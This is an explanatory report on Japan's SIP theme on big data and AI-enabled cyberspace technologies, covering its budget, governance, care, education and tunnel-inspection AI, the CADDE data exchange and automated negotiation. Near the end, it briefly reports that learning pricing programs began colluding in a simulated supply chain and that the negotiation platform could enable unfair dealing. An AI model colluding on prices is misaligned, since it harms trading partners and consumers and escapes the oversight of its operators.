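# Japan's SIP theme on Big Data and AI-Enabled Cyberspace Technologies, 2018 to 2022

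## How the theme was set up, funded and staffed

Big Data and AI-Enabled Cyberspace Technologies was a research theme that the Japanese government funded from fiscal 2018 to fiscal 2022 (the Japanese fiscal year starts in April), with a budget of about 11.6 billion yen. Companies, universities and national institutes built AI to support people who provide care, teach or serve customers. They also built software for exchanging data between organisations and, until fiscal 2020, software that lets AI systems with different owners negotiate with each other. The theme was one of twelve in the second phase of the Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP), a Cabinet Office scheme that funds research across ministries from basic work to practical use. Yuichiro Anzai, professor emeritus at Keio University and an adviser to the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, planned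 and led the theme as program director.

### Where the theme came from

SIP gives the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation decisions that would otherwise fall to separate ministries. In slides introducing the scheme, 内閣府 (the Cabinet Office) describes a top-down process in which the Council decides the themes, directors and budgets. Each program director holds a post in the Cabinet Office and chairs a promotion committee that includes the relevant ministries, so no single ministry runs the research. A Governing Board of the Council's expert members evaluates and advises on all the themes.

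The government started the second phase with a supplementary budget for fiscal 2017, which added 32.5 billion yen to the fund behind SIP. On 29 March 2018 the Council set out what the money was for in its implementation policy, 総合科学技術・イノベーション会議's *戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）第2期（平成29年度補正予算措置分）の実施方針* (2018). The policy gave this theme three tasks: human interaction technology that combines verbal and non-verbal information, a platform for linking data, and cooperation between AI systems. The search for directors was still under way, so Anzai, who took up the post in April, inherited the outline of the work.

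The subject goes back to Society 5.0, the government's name for a society that closely links digital systems and the physical world for economic and social ends. It is counted as the fifth stage, after hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. In March 2017 the government's Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy added a roadmap for industry, with productivity, health and care, and mobility as priority fields. In an economic package that December, the cabinet promised to build, within three years, an infrastructure for linking data scattered across ministries, local governments and companies.

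The Cabinet Office's *Research and Development Plan for Big-Data and AI-Enabled Cyberspace Technologies* (2019) cites all of this as reasons for the theme, along with a shrinking workforce and a forecast shortage of about 370,000 care workers in 2025. The plan also acknowledges that Japanese companies trailed American and Chinese ones in research papers and business use of AI, and argues that companies would struggle to bear the risk of such work alone.

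In the foreword to the theme's final report, NEDO's *ビッグデータ・AIを活用したサイバー空間基盤技術 研究成果報告書*, Anzai writes that Japan would clearly struggle to overtake the United States and China by developing AI in the same direction as they do. (NEDO, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, is the public agency that managed the theme's contracts and progress.) Anzai argues that Japan might win by drawing on an attentiveness to detail that he regards as characteristically Japanese, much as its postwar makers of cars and transistor radios succeeded through design and quality rooted in everyday life. He therefore focused the research on communication between people, in work that needs many people and where understanding each other is difficult. Care, teaching and customer service were the obvious fields to start with.

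Masaaki Mochimaru, who oversaw that part of the work, explains the economic reasoning in an interview in the same volume. Car buyers do not mind whether a person or a machine assembled the car, but fully automating a service tends to push its price down. At a sushi restaurant, for example, customers care little who shapes the rice in the kitchen, but they value being served by a person rather than a conveyor belt. He therefore argues that machines should take over the work customers do not see, and that AI should help the staff who serve them become skilled faster.

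It is a reasonable bet, though neither the foreword nor the interview gives figures for it. The foreword also dates from the end of the work, and the idea seems to have become more precise during the project. In 2019 and 2020 the Cabinet Office's plans mostly presented human interaction technology as collaboration between people and AI. By May 2022 NEDO's project page, *Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP) Phase 2*, described AI as supporting and enhancing "human interaction", which is much closer to Anzai's account.

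### The target: 20 applications, 10% each

The theme's one overall target was to create at least 20 practical applications, each raising productivity by 10% or more on measures such as working time, speed of learning or error rate. This target appears in the first draft of the plan, 内閣府's *ビッグデータ・AI を活用したサイバー空間基盤技術 研究開発計画（案）*, and again in the final report.

A footnote explains that "or the like" also covers comprehension, safety and energy saving, and that improving any one measure on the list is enough, compared with before the technology was introduced. An error rate that falls from 2.0% to 1.8% therefore meets the threshold, as does a 10% gain in how fast trainees learn a single task, even if that task takes a few minutes of their day. The plan nevertheless links the target to a national goal of 2% yearly growth in output per hour worked. A gain on one task raises output per hour only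 in proportion to the time the task takes, and the target does not specify that proportion.

"Practical application" is just as loose. It could mean a product on sale or a tool that one nursing home tried for a month. Neither the target nor its footnote requires a minimum number of users, a set trial length, a comparison group or measurement by someone outside the project. The target also does not divide the 20 among the lines of research. A project with a very small improvement would count the same as one with a large and lasting improvement.

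The Cabinet Office evidently saw some of this. In the revised plan of July 2020, 内閣府's *ビッグデータ・AI を活用したサイバー空間基盤技術 研究開発計画* (2020), it undertook to set new, measurable indicators during that fiscal year, taking social and economic needs into account. The headline figure of 20 did not change, but according to the final report, the human interaction projects received new final goals from fiscal 2021. The theme also named people responsible for the projects' social implementation, SIP's term for putting research results into use as products, services, standards or rules.

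### Four strands

Work on human interaction technology, the theme's name for AI that supports dealings between people, ran for the full five years, fiscal 2018 to 2022. Much of the technology is multimodal, combining several kinds of input such as speech, facial expression and gesture. The Cabinet Office divided the strand into support for skilled work with people, spoken dialogue, learning and nursing care. It was by far the broadest part of the theme, with 18 of the 26 project chapters in NEDO's final report.

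The strand on cross-domain data exchange also ran from fiscal 2018 to 2022. It aimed to let users find and obtain data that government, industry and universities hold separately, without first gathering everything in one place. Organisations install software called a connector to offer or obtain data, while the data stay with their owner. The researchers were to build the system within three years and bring it into full operation within five.

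In automatic negotiation, AI systems with different owners bargain to reach terms that suit both. Work on it ran from fiscal 2018 to 2020 and consisted of one project on trade between companies and another on health and care.

The architecture strand ran only in fiscal 2019 and was not in the first draft of the plan. Its sixteen projects were to produce a common blueprint for smart cities and for the handling of personal data, so that cities and companies could connect systems they had built separately. The blueprint divides each system into eight layers, which from top to bottom are strategy, rules, organisation, business, functions, data, data linkage and physical assets such as sensors. Some participants had expected to continue. The travel company JTB, for example, planned to add a system for selling shared tourism data in later years. From fiscal 2021, only the human interaction and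 data exchange strands remained.

### Who answered for what

Anzai drew up the research plan, led its execution and reported to the Governing Board. He also chaired the promotion committee, which coordinated the ministries and had the Cabinet Office as its secretariat. The Cabinet Office's *ＳＩＰ（第2期）研究開発計画の概要* (2018), an overview of the second phase, names the government's IT strategy office and the ministries responsible for communications, education, health and industry.

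Most of the steering probably happened in a small conference of Anzai, the sub-directors, the strategy coordinator and NEDO, which met about twice a month to discuss policy and check progress. The larger committee did not hold its second meeting until 23 July 2019, more than a year after Anzai's appointment. The agenda, 内閣府's *「ビッグデータ・AIを活用したサイバー空間基盤技術」 第二回 推進委員会 議事次第* (2019), allots one hour to the evaluation results, the draft research plan and the schedule, and the finished plan is dated two days later.

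NEDO ran the open calls, signed the contracts, handled the money and reported on progress to the Cabinet Office. The Governing Board was responsible for evaluations. Before each yearly evaluation, the research leaders assessed their own projects, and Anzai then assessed the whole theme and decided which groups should continue. NEDO assessed only whether it had followed the administrative rules for spending.

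Four sub-directors served under Anzai:

- Masaaki Mochimaru, of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), had overall charge of human interaction technology.
- Atsunori Kanemura, a company president, looked after the advanced AI within that strand.
- Noboru Koshizuka, of the University of Tokyo, was responsible for data exchange and for architecture.
- Takashi Washio, of Osaka University, was responsible for automatic negotiation.

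As strategy coordinator, Takayoshi Kawakami of the consulting firm Industrial Growth Platform was responsible for working out how the results would reach users and markets.

Kanemura became a sub-director later than the other three. The Cabinet Office's plans of July 2019 and July 2020 list only those three, while the final report and a later Cabinet Office brochure, *Big-data and AI-enabled cyberspace technologies*, list all four. So for at least the first two years, the largest strand had a single sub-director, a specialist in ergonomics and biomechanics, and no separate one for AI.

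Mochimaru, Koshizuka and Washio all came from institutions that also took part in the research, which is hard to avoid in a specialised field. As a safeguard, the plan barred people with an interest in an application from judging it, and left NEDO to define who had such an interest.

### The money

The yearly totals come from NEDO's *２０２２年度実施方針* (2022), its implementation policy for the final year.

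| Fiscal year | Budget (million yen) |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 3,000 |
| 2019 | 2,030 |
| 2020 | 2,085 |
| 2021 | 2,348 |
| 2022 | 2,135 (planned) |
| Total | 11,598 |

These figures are budgets, not audited spending, and NEDO warned that the fiscal 2022 figure might change. If the first year's 3 billion yen came entirely from the supplementary budget, the theme received about 9% of that budget, slightly more than an equal share among the twelve themes. The theme's budget then fell by roughly a third and never returned to its first-year level. It was lowest in fiscal 2019, even though that was the year of the sixteen architecture projects, and the totals do not show how the government paid for them.

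How much each strand received is not public. The Council said in March 2018 that the research plan would include a funding plan, but the published plans of 2019 and 2020 have no chapter on funding. NEDO gives only totals for the whole theme, so readers cannot work out what the care technology or the connector cost. 内閣府's *戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP） 2019年度追加配分案件* (2019) does break down some supplementary awards. It lists an extra 350 million yen for this theme: 100 million for a consortium to spread the human interaction results, and 250 million for three data exchange activities. It is unclear whether NEDO's total for fiscal 2019 includes this sum. The awards are also a poor guide to the main budget, because they paid for speeding up particular pieces of work.

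The Cabinet Office also expected companies to contribute 20 to 30% of total research costs, in staff and materials as well as cash, and set a goal of 40% for fiscal 2020. With public funding of 11.6 billion yen, a share of 20 to 30% would mean roughly 2.9 to 5.0 billion yen from industry over the five years. This range reflects what the government hoped for, since the plans set the share in advance.

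### Who took part

The contents pages of the final report name 53 organisations as participants in the projects, not counting the two consultancies that wrote background surveys.

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies and their subsidiaries | 18 | Hitachi, NEC, Fujitsu, KDDI, NTT |
| Start-ups and other small companies | 11 | aba, ExaWizards, Allm |
| Universities | 13 | Tokyo, Kyoto, Tsukuba, Keio |
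| National research institutes | 6 | AIST, RIKEN, National Institute of Informatics |
| Associations and local public bodies | 5 | Digital Content Association of Japan |

The division between large and small companies is approximate because NEDO does not sort participants by size. The count includes each member of a corporate group separately, so NTT and three of its affiliates count as four. It excludes subcontractors, of which the JTB project alone had three.

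Large information technology companies and the National Institute of Informatics did most of the data exchange work. Universities led most of the learning projects, but three smaller companies, aba, ExaWizards and Allm, led the three projects in care. These companies would also have to sell the technology they developed with public money.

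## AI to support people in care, teaching and customer service

The central idea of the human interaction strand was that AI should follow an encounter between two people and advise one of them, who then decides what to do. In NEDO's final report, Kanemura, the sub-director for AI, gives the example of two passengers who have missed a flight. One is on the way home from a holiday and would happily fly the next day, while the other has a business meeting, must arrive that day and might accept a flight to a nearby airport. The passengers may not explain this, but an experienced agent works it out from their expressions, manner, clothes and luggage, and makes each a different offer. A new agent may miss these cues, and no rule book could cover every case.

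AI would help the new agent by using cameras and microphones to pick up the customer's speech, expressions and gestures. Software would combine these with the context to infer the customer's state, then suggest an action through an earpiece or a screen. Context matters because the same frown can mean different things. A customer who frowns during an explanation may need a clearer one, but if the agent has just refused a request, repeating the refusal will make things worse.

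The Cabinet Office's 2019 plan promised AI support for "situational decision-making", and staff still made the decisions. Kanemura concedes that AI cannot read people's inner feelings accurately. The projects aimed only to detect what was useful for providing a service.

### From reading emotions to giving advice

AIST and Tohoku University worked on the first two steps. They surveyed more than 1,000 people with experience as airport ground staff and recorded ten current staff in mock encounters. Experienced and new staff differed in how long they took to propose a solution. The researchers then had 26 actors perform 126 short scenarios, covering six kinds of service business, three stages of an encounter and seven emotional states. They used the recordings to adapt a model that estimates emotion from the sound of a person's voice and the words they say.

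The model matched the best results on a public English dataset. NEDO also reports high performance on Japanese customer service speech, but gives no figure. Actors who know which emotion to show probably make it more obvious than real customers do.

For the third step, University of Tokyo researchers turned a family restaurant's service manual into a model that plans what staff should do next, based on factors such as whether the customer is in a hurry. The researchers still had to enter the customer's state by hand.

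The company Kotoba Design combined all three steps in a system for serving customers by video call. Within about a second, the system can recommend a document to show the customer or warn staff that they are doing all the talking. The company tested it with two travel agents and 17 people considering a trip. Nine spoke to an agent who had the AI's help, and eight to an agent who did not. Kotoba Design defined productivity as the customers' ratings of the travel plan and the explanation, divided by the length of the call in minutes.

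Productivity was 50% higher with the AI for one agent and 19% lower for the other. Kotoba Design suggests that the second agent was less used to presenting with documents. That may explain the difference, but the trial, probably the theme's most direct test of its central idea, was too small to rule out chance.

### MICSUS: interviewing older people

The best-tested system, MICSUS (Multimodal Interactive Care Support System), departs from that idea by talking to older people on its own. It conducts part of an interview in place of a care manager, who checks the answers afterwards. KDDI, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) and NEC Solution Innovators built it to save care managers time and to give isolated older people more conversation.

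MICSUS asks a scripted question, such as whether the person eats three meals a day, and speech recognition turns the answer into text. A language model classifies the answer as yes, no, don't know, a refusal, a rejection of the question's premise or something else. If the answer invites small talk, MICSUS pauses the script, replies with related information from the web and then returns to its questions. It also estimates from the face and voice whether the person is pleased, displeased, surprised or neutral, and can end the script early if it repeatedly detects signs of displeasure.

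NICT based the language model, HBERT, on BERT, a widely used model for interpreting text. HBERT takes in the pronunciation of an answer as well as its written form, which helps when speech recognition makes a mistake. In Japanese, for example, "I drink it" (*nondemasu*) sounds much like "I'm flying" (*tondemasu*). If "I'm flying" appears in reply to a question about drinking water, HBERT can still interpret it as a yes. NICT trained the model on about 350 gigabytes of web text and more than 2.5 million specially prepared language items.

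For the scripts, the team recorded 90 real interviews by care professionals and wrote about 6,000 questions, following a care management method that the health ministry promotes. They also adjusted the emotion estimates to each person's resting face, because standard software can mistake an older person's normal expression for disgust.

In fiscal 2022, 13 older people spoke to MICSUS every day for 15 days, and another 36 had four conversations in a single day. Three evaluators judged the results by majority vote.

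| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Appropriate response to what the person said | 93.2% of 4,924 turns |
| Correct interpretation of answers to yes/no questions | 94.0% |
| Correct extraction of key words from open answers | 83.2% |
| Appropriate small talk | 90.9% of 451 replies |
| Small talk that drew a smile or an interested answer | 54.3% of 451 replies |

These are solid results for a prototype. The weakest figure, for open answers, matters most for care because someone might mention a new pain or a fall in one. Most errors came from speech recognition.

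The team also checked whether people wanted the small talk by having 32 of them try MICSUS with and without it, in varying order. Twenty-two preferred the version with small talk, one preferred the version without, and nine had no preference. This is better evidence than Mochimaru's remark that some users smiled at the system or promised to try its tips. Neither shows that MICSUS made anyone healthier or less lonely, which NEDO presents only as a hope.

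The main productivity result is a 69% cut in the time care managers spent on collecting and recording the information, from an average of 7.0 minutes in person to 2.2 minutes checking and correcting MICSUS's record. This far exceeded the project's 10% target. However, the 90 interviews the team recorded lasted about 30 minutes each, so a saving of 4.8 minutes is modest by comparison. NEDO points out that care managers would save far more time, including travel, if they made fewer visits. But older people would then see fewer people, which would work against the aim of reducing isolation.

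NICT's work on speech translation does not appear to have been part of the theme. None of the projects named in the Cabinet Office's 2019 plan is about translation, and the contents pages of the final report list NICT only for MICSUS. The theme's closest work to translation was an emotion model that works in several languages and an English-learning app in which pupils could consult DeepL, a commercial translation service. NICT and KDDI paid for some components of MICSUS from budgets outside SIP.

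### aba: excretion sensors and care schedules

Many care homes expect residents to use the toilet at set times, which is hard on both residents and staff. The start-up aba already sold a sensor that detects excretion by smell. Under the SIP theme, the company tried to tell urine from faeces, predict when each resident would need help and plan staff schedules around those predictions.

The hardware took several attempts. Small sensors attached to nappies would not stay in place, and their batteries could run out or be swallowed. The cables on wired versions could tangle. A seat cushion for the day and a bed sheet for the night gave more stable readings. The pandemic closed test sites, and aba collected 1,198 records for its nappy sensors instead of the planned 2,400.

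In a test of about a week at two care homes, the system gave 47 correct alerts and 5 false ones, and missed one event. These results are promising for detecting excretion in general, but only four of the records involved faeces, too few to show how well the sensor distinguishes faeces from urine.

The trial of the scheduling software went worse than NEDO's summary suggests. It ran in one nursing home over five days, from 6:30 to 8:30 a.m., the busiest time. Two experienced care workers and one new one looked after seven residents. The schedule was meant to help the new worker decide what to do next.

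| Care worker | Total time for seven residents |
|---|---|
| Experienced, no schedule | 47 min 3 s |
| New, no schedule | 77 min 53 s |
| New, with schedule, excluding urgent calls | 89 min 40 s |
| New, with schedule, including urgent calls | 92 min 43 s |

The trial does not show that the software saves time. With the schedule, the new worker took 15% longer, even excluding urgent calls. NEDO acknowledges that the total rose, but highlights that care took less time for four of the seven residents, with an average reduction of 14.5% per person. That figure is close to the average for those four alone. For the other three, the time rose by 29% to 95%. Slower care is not necessarily worse, and the new worker said the schedule removed hesitation and made it easier to concentrate, which may well be true.

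aba also made a simpler change that seems to have helped more, letting staff enter records on a smartphone instead of at a computer at the end of the shift. On days with a lot to record, overtime fell from one or two hours to between half an hour and an hour.

### Allm: how much of the platform came from the theme

Allm's platform, Team, lets care workers, nurses and doctors share information about the people they look after. Anzai's March 2023 report to the Governing Board counts 2,850 paying facilities in August 2022. The final report gives 3,000 facilities and more than 60,000 care workers and nurses for the final year. These figures show how widely Team was used, but they are little evidence of what the theme's AI achieved, because Team was the base for Allm's research and most of the AI had yet to be added.

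Some of the parts the theme paid for were already available to users. Allm connected heart monitors, blood pressure meters and other devices to Team, and released a screen for recording the behavioural symptoms of dementia. It also used MRI scans from 4,600 Japanese people to develop a tool that measures brain volume from such scans, and had the tool certified as a medical device.

The AI results are harder to judge because the chapter is inconsistent. According to the text, a model for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, reached its target of 95% accuracy in the final year. A summary chart still gives 85% for recordings from portable heart monitors. Another model matched specialists' prescribing decisions for dementia in 93% of cases, which met the 93% target given in the text but not the 95% target in the chart.

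Perhaps the most useful model for care homes, built by Allm using 14 million records, searches the notes that staff leave for the next shift. It identified 74% of the people who went on to have a fracture within six months, and mentions of unsteadiness were an important sign. In a survey, 80% of care workers and nurses found a related guide to the side effects of medicines helpful, but NEDO does not report whether the model or the guide prevented falls.

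Allm also faced an economic problem that could affect any similar tool. Japan's public care insurance pays providers largely by time, so those that work faster can lose income. Allm therefore assessed productivity by how many people one care worker could look after. Using a model rather than a trial, it estimated a gain of more than 10% for a particular group.

### BookRoll: learning from how pupils study

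Kyoto University's BookRoll shows teaching materials in a web browser and records what pupils do with them, including turning pages, highlighting text and writing answers by hand. A dashboard turns these records into charts for teachers and pupils. Other tools estimate which topics a pupil has understood and recommend what to study next from 8,994 maths problems and about 550 English picture books.

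The clearest comparison involved 47 first-year high school pupils, who could read English books in their own time for three weeks. Those with a tool for setting goals and tracking progress read 6,953 words, compared with 1,794 for those without it. These figures don't measure how much English the pupils learned.

In another trial, 120 first-year junior high school pupils used the system for a year, and their reading speed rose from 99 to 132 words a minute. NEDO reports no comparison group, and pupils of that age would normally read faster after a year of English lessons. The handwriting analysis got full marks for ease of use, but from only two teachers.

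A University of Tokyo project taught English through manga. Nineteen university students studied this way for a month and took the TOEIC English test before and after. Scores rose by 15.2% for students whose writing exercises reused words they had just met, and by 6.6% for the rest. The project aimed for a 20% rise, which it reached only among seven students in the first group who had started with scores below 600.

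### Training waiters and inspecting tunnels

AIST's virtual reality training teaches restaurant staff to notice what customers need and decide whom to serve first. Trainees wear a headset and look after several tables at once. Customers run low on food and water, and those who wait too long become visibly restless. Trainers can replay the session from different viewpoints and add comments.

In fiscal 2020, trainers at a partner company tried an early version. They liked it and said that the waiting customers put real pressure on the trainee. The session also showed that the timing needed work, because AIST had made each event shorter than in real service. The following year, to make the customers more realistic, AIST booked an entire restaurant at lunchtime and recorded 60 mystery diners. When AIST wrote its chapter, it was still working on its trial with new staff in working restaurants,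 so it had not measured the effect on their skills.

One of the strand's strongest technical results came from tunnel inspection, which has much less to do with human interaction. Inspectors normally tap concrete with a hammer and listen for hidden cavities. The new system makes the surface vibrate with one laser, measures the vibration with another and uses AI to rate the concrete. Its ratings matched those of human inspectors at 90.4% of 1,846 points in a working road tunnel. It made the dangerous kind of error, rating the concrete as healthier than the inspectors did, at only 0.7% of points.

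The evidence for the gain claimed for a related training system is much weaker. RIKEN, a national research institute, assumed that its software could do 40% of an experienced inspector's teaching. From this, and without timing any trainees, it calculated that training would take 1.4 years instead of two and that productivity would rise by about 43%.

### Why models were easier to share than data

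The theme was also supposed to produce data that others could use. Mochimaru says the projects could release some of it, with participants' consent and after removing or replacing identifying details. Releasing care and education data proved difficult because it reveals so much about individuals, and he argues that Japan needs rules and public agreement before organisations can share it.

Several projects had difficulty collecting or sharing personal data. aba gave up on tracking care workers with cameras and used Bluetooth beacons instead, because people disliked having cameras in bedrooms, even when the software kept only outlines of the body. Okayama University collected study records from about 12,000 learners, but postponed setting up a company to use them after finding more obstacles to sharing than it had expected. Its researchers warn that such detailed records could identify individual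 pupils.

When the projects could not release data, they tried to release trained models instead. Another company can adapt such a model with a small amount of its own data, without seeing the original recordings. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the work harder to check, because outsiders who have only the model cannot easily tell whose data it was trained on, or whether it works equally well for people missing from that data.

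### Getting the results into use

AIST and the Digital Content Association of Japan ran a consortium to spread the results. Mochimaru argues that after five years of government support, the technology will spread only if other people see it working and learn how to build their own. The consortium was to publicise the technology, match developers with customers and schools, and help set international standards. AIST was also to collect the projects' software in the consortium for member companies to use.

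Anzai's report sets out the companies' launch plans for fiscal 2023 to 2025. It dates from the last days of the funding, so it doesn't show what the companies went on to sell.

| Technology | Position by March 2023 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| MICSUS | Tested prototype | License it and develop it into a general dialogue platform |
| aba's sensor and scheduling | Prototypes | Sell both as products; no date for a related toilet monitoring system |
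| Allm's AI | Team on sale, MRI tool certified | Add five AI modules to Team |
| AIST's VR training | Working system | Dai Nippon Printing to run paid trials, then sell it |
| Kotoba Design's video call support | Prototype | Sell to travel agencies, then other industries |
| Laser tunnel inspection | Approved for use in public road tenders | Sell inspection services, later export through development aid |

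The only education product listed in these plans is a service for state schools from NTT Communications, which already had a learning platform to offer it on. BookRoll is not included. Kyoto University intended to spread it through an association of researchers, teachers, officials and companies.

Some launches also depended on decisions outside the companies' control. Allm needed regulatory approval for several of its medical tools. Photon Labo, which was responsible for selling the tunnel system, did not expect wide use until the transport ministry revised its inspection guidelines. The company expected that revision in March 2024.

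## Linking data and AI systems that belong to different organisations

The data exchange strand dealt with existing data that outsiders struggle to find or use. In an interview in NEDO's final report, Koshizuka, the sub-director responsible, says that Japan has good data systems within individual fields, but people outside a field cannot tell what data it has or where. For example, different institutions record rain, earthquakes, landslides and volcanic eruptions, and a city preparing for disasters cannot easily combine their records. Koshizuka also expected Europe to ask exporters for carbon emissions data. A car battery maker would then need figures from every supplier of parts and chemicals.

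Even public data are rarely compatible. In the project's trials, cities included different items in their hazard maps, and different models of electric car recorded different data. Data owners also set different terms, with some data free to all and some available only for a fee or to particular users.

### Why the theme avoided a central store

NEDO considered it too hard to copy everything into a single database. Users would have one place to search and one format to learn, but someone would have to run the database, and every owner would have to trust them with its data.

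The theme instead chose a federated design called CADDE (Connector Architecture for Decentralized Data Exchange), which links the separate systems through a network of connectors. The name is pronounced "jadde", after the Turkish word for road. Each field can keep its existing system, and owners still decide who gets which data.

This choice also has drawbacks. Every organisation must install a connector, describe its data and keep both up to date, and the first organisation to join gains nothing until another joins. The network also needs some shared services, such as a common search, so someone must still operate part of the system. NEDO acknowledges that it had not yet arranged who would run and update these services in the long term.

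### One exchange, step by step

Hitachi, NEC, Fujitsu and the National Institute of Informatics built the connector and the services around it. In fiscal 2021, SB Technology and Fujitsu tested them with four cities: Aizuwakamatsu, Mito, Tajimi and Kakogawa. The cities wanted to see how much their electric official cars cut carbon dioxide emissions.

To begin an exchange, the provider describes its data in a catalogue. The builders drew up a common list of 89 items for these descriptions, and a tool that suggests entries cut the work of filling them in by up to 62%. A search service then gathers catalogues from many websites. By August 2022 it covered 62 sites and more than 95,000 entries, or over 160,000 with academic data. It included nearly 400 municipalities, just over a fifth of the total.

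Searches can still fail when people use different words for the same thing. In a trial in Sapporo, a shared vocabulary let users find a road by its official number or its everyday name. The builders had hoped to match the vocabularies of different fields automatically, but in a test on manufacturing terms the software's first suggestion was rarely right, so they made a tool that helps experts do the matching. Software for matching table columns did much better, and its matches agreed with people's on 96.4% of items in 116 sets of open data from medical institutions.

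Once users have found the data, they may have to agree to terms. Open data need no contract, but for paid or restricted data, CADDE can pass the user to a data market, where the user and the provider make a contract. The builders connected CADDE to one such market, run by the company EverySense, and specified an interface for others.

CADDE then checks who the user is (authentication) and what that user may obtain (authorisation). It can work with a field's existing login systems. The electric car trial did not depend on this step in its first year, and the team planned to add it in fiscal 2022.

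To transfer data, the user's connector sends a request to the provider's connector, which fetches the data from the provider's system and returns them. Neither side needs to know how the other's system works. The connectors handle ordinary file transfers and NGSI, an interface common in smart city systems. In the trial, they collected data on the cars' electricity use and the output of solar panels on car park roofs. The team still had to convert each car model's data to a common format.

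Finally, a provenance record shows where the data came from, who exchanged them and how they changed. The builders stored it on a blockchain, a ledger shared among several operators, so that no single operator could easily alter it. The carmaker that supplied the vehicle data used the record to track where they went. But the record contains only what participants' software reports, so if someone copied the data and passed them on by other means, the transfer would probably not be recorded.

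The four cities could use the resulting dashboard to compare their cars with each other and with petrol cars. On a seven-point scale, users rated CADDE 5 to 7 for effectiveness but 4 or below for comfort of use, because they had to type commands to collect data. NEDO does not say how many users gave ratings. It concludes that the dashboard would encourage cities to switch to electric cars, but does not report any change in purchases or emissions.

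The team also consulted 18 municipalities, which liked the automatic collection but wanted a simpler screen and help from companies. Some said that gathering electricity and fuel figures from every department took a lot of staff time. A connector could reduce that work, but only once the departments keep the figures in a form it can read.

The widest test joined data systems from seven SIP themes, including disaster response, farming, hospitals and self-driving cars. It brought together 65 datasets and produced 11 ideas for using them. It was a useful test of whether very different systems could connect, although all seven themes belonged to the same government programme and their teams had good reason to take part.

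### Links to Europe

CADDE resembles the connectors of International Data Spaces (IDS), a European design for exchanging data while its owners keep control of it. IDS connectors also handle data exchange for GAIA-X, a European initiative to link separate data systems under common rules.

The project demonstrated an exchange with IDS in which the Japanese and European sides obtained data from each other using a connector from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The two sides used different versions of NGSI, so the team built an adapter to translate between them. The requests also passed through Fraunhofer's authentication system.

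This showed that the transfer worked. A full link would also require the two systems' catalogues, access controls and provenance records to work together, and NEDO acknowledges that some functions did not yet work together. NEDO also leaves governance and business questions for later.

The link to GAIA-X was still a plan. The Data Society Alliance, which was to take over CADDE, had signed a memorandum of understanding with GAIA-X, and NEDO expected their systems to connect. A diagram of planned links in Anzai's March 2023 report also includes Catena-X, the car industry's data network.

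In a smaller piece of work on digital signatures, the team tested a common interface with Japanese and European providers of signature services. It then proposed an addition for managing the signature keys, and the technical committee of the Cloud Signature Consortium, an international standards group, accepted it. Formal standardisation was still under way when NEDO published its report.

### A common blueprint for cities and personal data

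A service built for one city may not run in another if their rules, functions and formats differ, even if a connector can move data between them. The eight-layer blueprint of fiscal 2019 was meant to help with this problem.

NEC tested the idea by moving a service from Toyama to Takamatsu. The service combined information on restaurants, shared bicycles and travel routes. Some of Takamatsu's data were missing, closed or inconsistent. Even so, NEDO reports that development with common formats and easily connected private systems took about 80% less time than building the service from scratch. Both cities already used FIWARE, a widely used smart city platform, so the saving may be smaller elsewhere.

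Another project, by Dai Nippon Printing, Fujitsu and NTT Data, studied how to move data between "information banks", which manage people's personal data and pass them to companies with their consent. Consent was a problem because customers would also have to accept the second bank's privacy policy and terms, and the three companies doubted that people would read and understand them all.

Koshizuka says that the government's "super cities" and "digital garden city nation" programmes refer to the blueprint, as do individual ministries' smart city policies.

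### AI systems that bargain

Organisations that share data can still have different interests, and automatic negotiation is one way for them to seek agreement. Each company has an AI agent with a utility function, a formula that scores how good a possible deal is for that company. The agents exchange offers until one accepts or the talks end. An agent does not know the other side's formula, but can estimate it from the offers the other agent makes, accepts and rejects.

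NEC, Oki, the trading company Toyota Tsusho, Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology and the University of Tokyo applied this to supply chains. Their agents bargained over quantity, delivery date and price. In an invented example, a buyer needs 1,000 parts and would prefer them soon, but the supplier would have to pay overtime to deliver quickly.

| Delivery | Worth to buyer, per part | Cost to supplier, per part | Gain to share |
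|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 days | 120 yen | 105 yen | 15 yen |
| In 10 days | 110 yen | 85 yen | 25 yen |

Each agent can see only its own column. The buyer's agent opens with 95 yen for delivery in 5 days, which the supplier's agent rejects because the supplier would lose 10 yen a part. It offers two alternatives: 115 yen for 5 days or 105 yen for 10. Both would leave the buyer with a gain of 5 yen, but the buyer's agent infers from the second that a later date makes the parts cheaper to supply. It therefore proposes 95 yen for 10 days, and the supplier's agent accepts. The buyer gains 15 yen a part and the supplier 10, and no price for delivery in 5 days could have given both as much.

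Before accepting an offer, the supplier's agent must check whether the factory can deliver. Making a new production plan for every offer would take too long, so the researchers gave the agent a table showing, for each date, how much capacity was available, how much was already reserved and how much more the factory could add. This brought negotiations within the 30-minute target. In a simulation limited to price and delivery date, one company could negotiate with about five others in roughly ten seconds. The team also connected a demonstration to part of a real factory, and the process fitted normal business practice.

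The researchers also found that pricing programs that learned by trial and error began to collude in a simplified supply chain without explicit communication. The amount of collusion depended on the learning method. People could also use the negotiation platform for unfair dealing, as the researchers showed. These risks matter because, as NEDO notes, countries had not yet developed laws for automated negotiation.

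After public funding ended in fiscal 2020, the partners continued with their own money. They set up a consortium in 2021 and tried the AI in real parts purchasing in fiscal 2022, aiming for practical use from fiscal 2023. NEDO gives no results for the purchasing trial. In September 2020, a United Nations body for trade standards approved a project on a common negotiation protocol.

The second project, led by Keio University with RIKEN and three medical partners, worked on health and care. It proposed separate agents for a carer and the person receiving care, which would negotiate to find what suited both. Most of its reported results concern the underlying system, which releases health data only as patients have agreed and can connect to electronic records through an international standard. The partners said they had met their five-year goals in two and a half years and aimed to win more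 than half of the market within another five years. NEDO gives no figures on whether the negotiation improved care.

### CADDE after March 2023

The theme handed CADDE to the Data Society Alliance, which two data associations formed by merging in April 2021. The alliance had 167 member organisations by August 2022. Under the national data strategy of June 2021, SIP would develop the tools and the alliance's DATA-EX initiative would put them into full operation.

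The meaning of DATA-EX seems to have changed. In his interview for the final report, Koshizuka describes it as a platform due to open in 2023. In slides from that year, Data Society Alliance (2023) uses the name for a range of activities that provide common technology and standards so that each field can build its own "data space". These activities include CADDE and tools for checking and analysing data. The change may be sensible, but it makes success harder to judge because a range of activities, unlike a platform, has no users to count.

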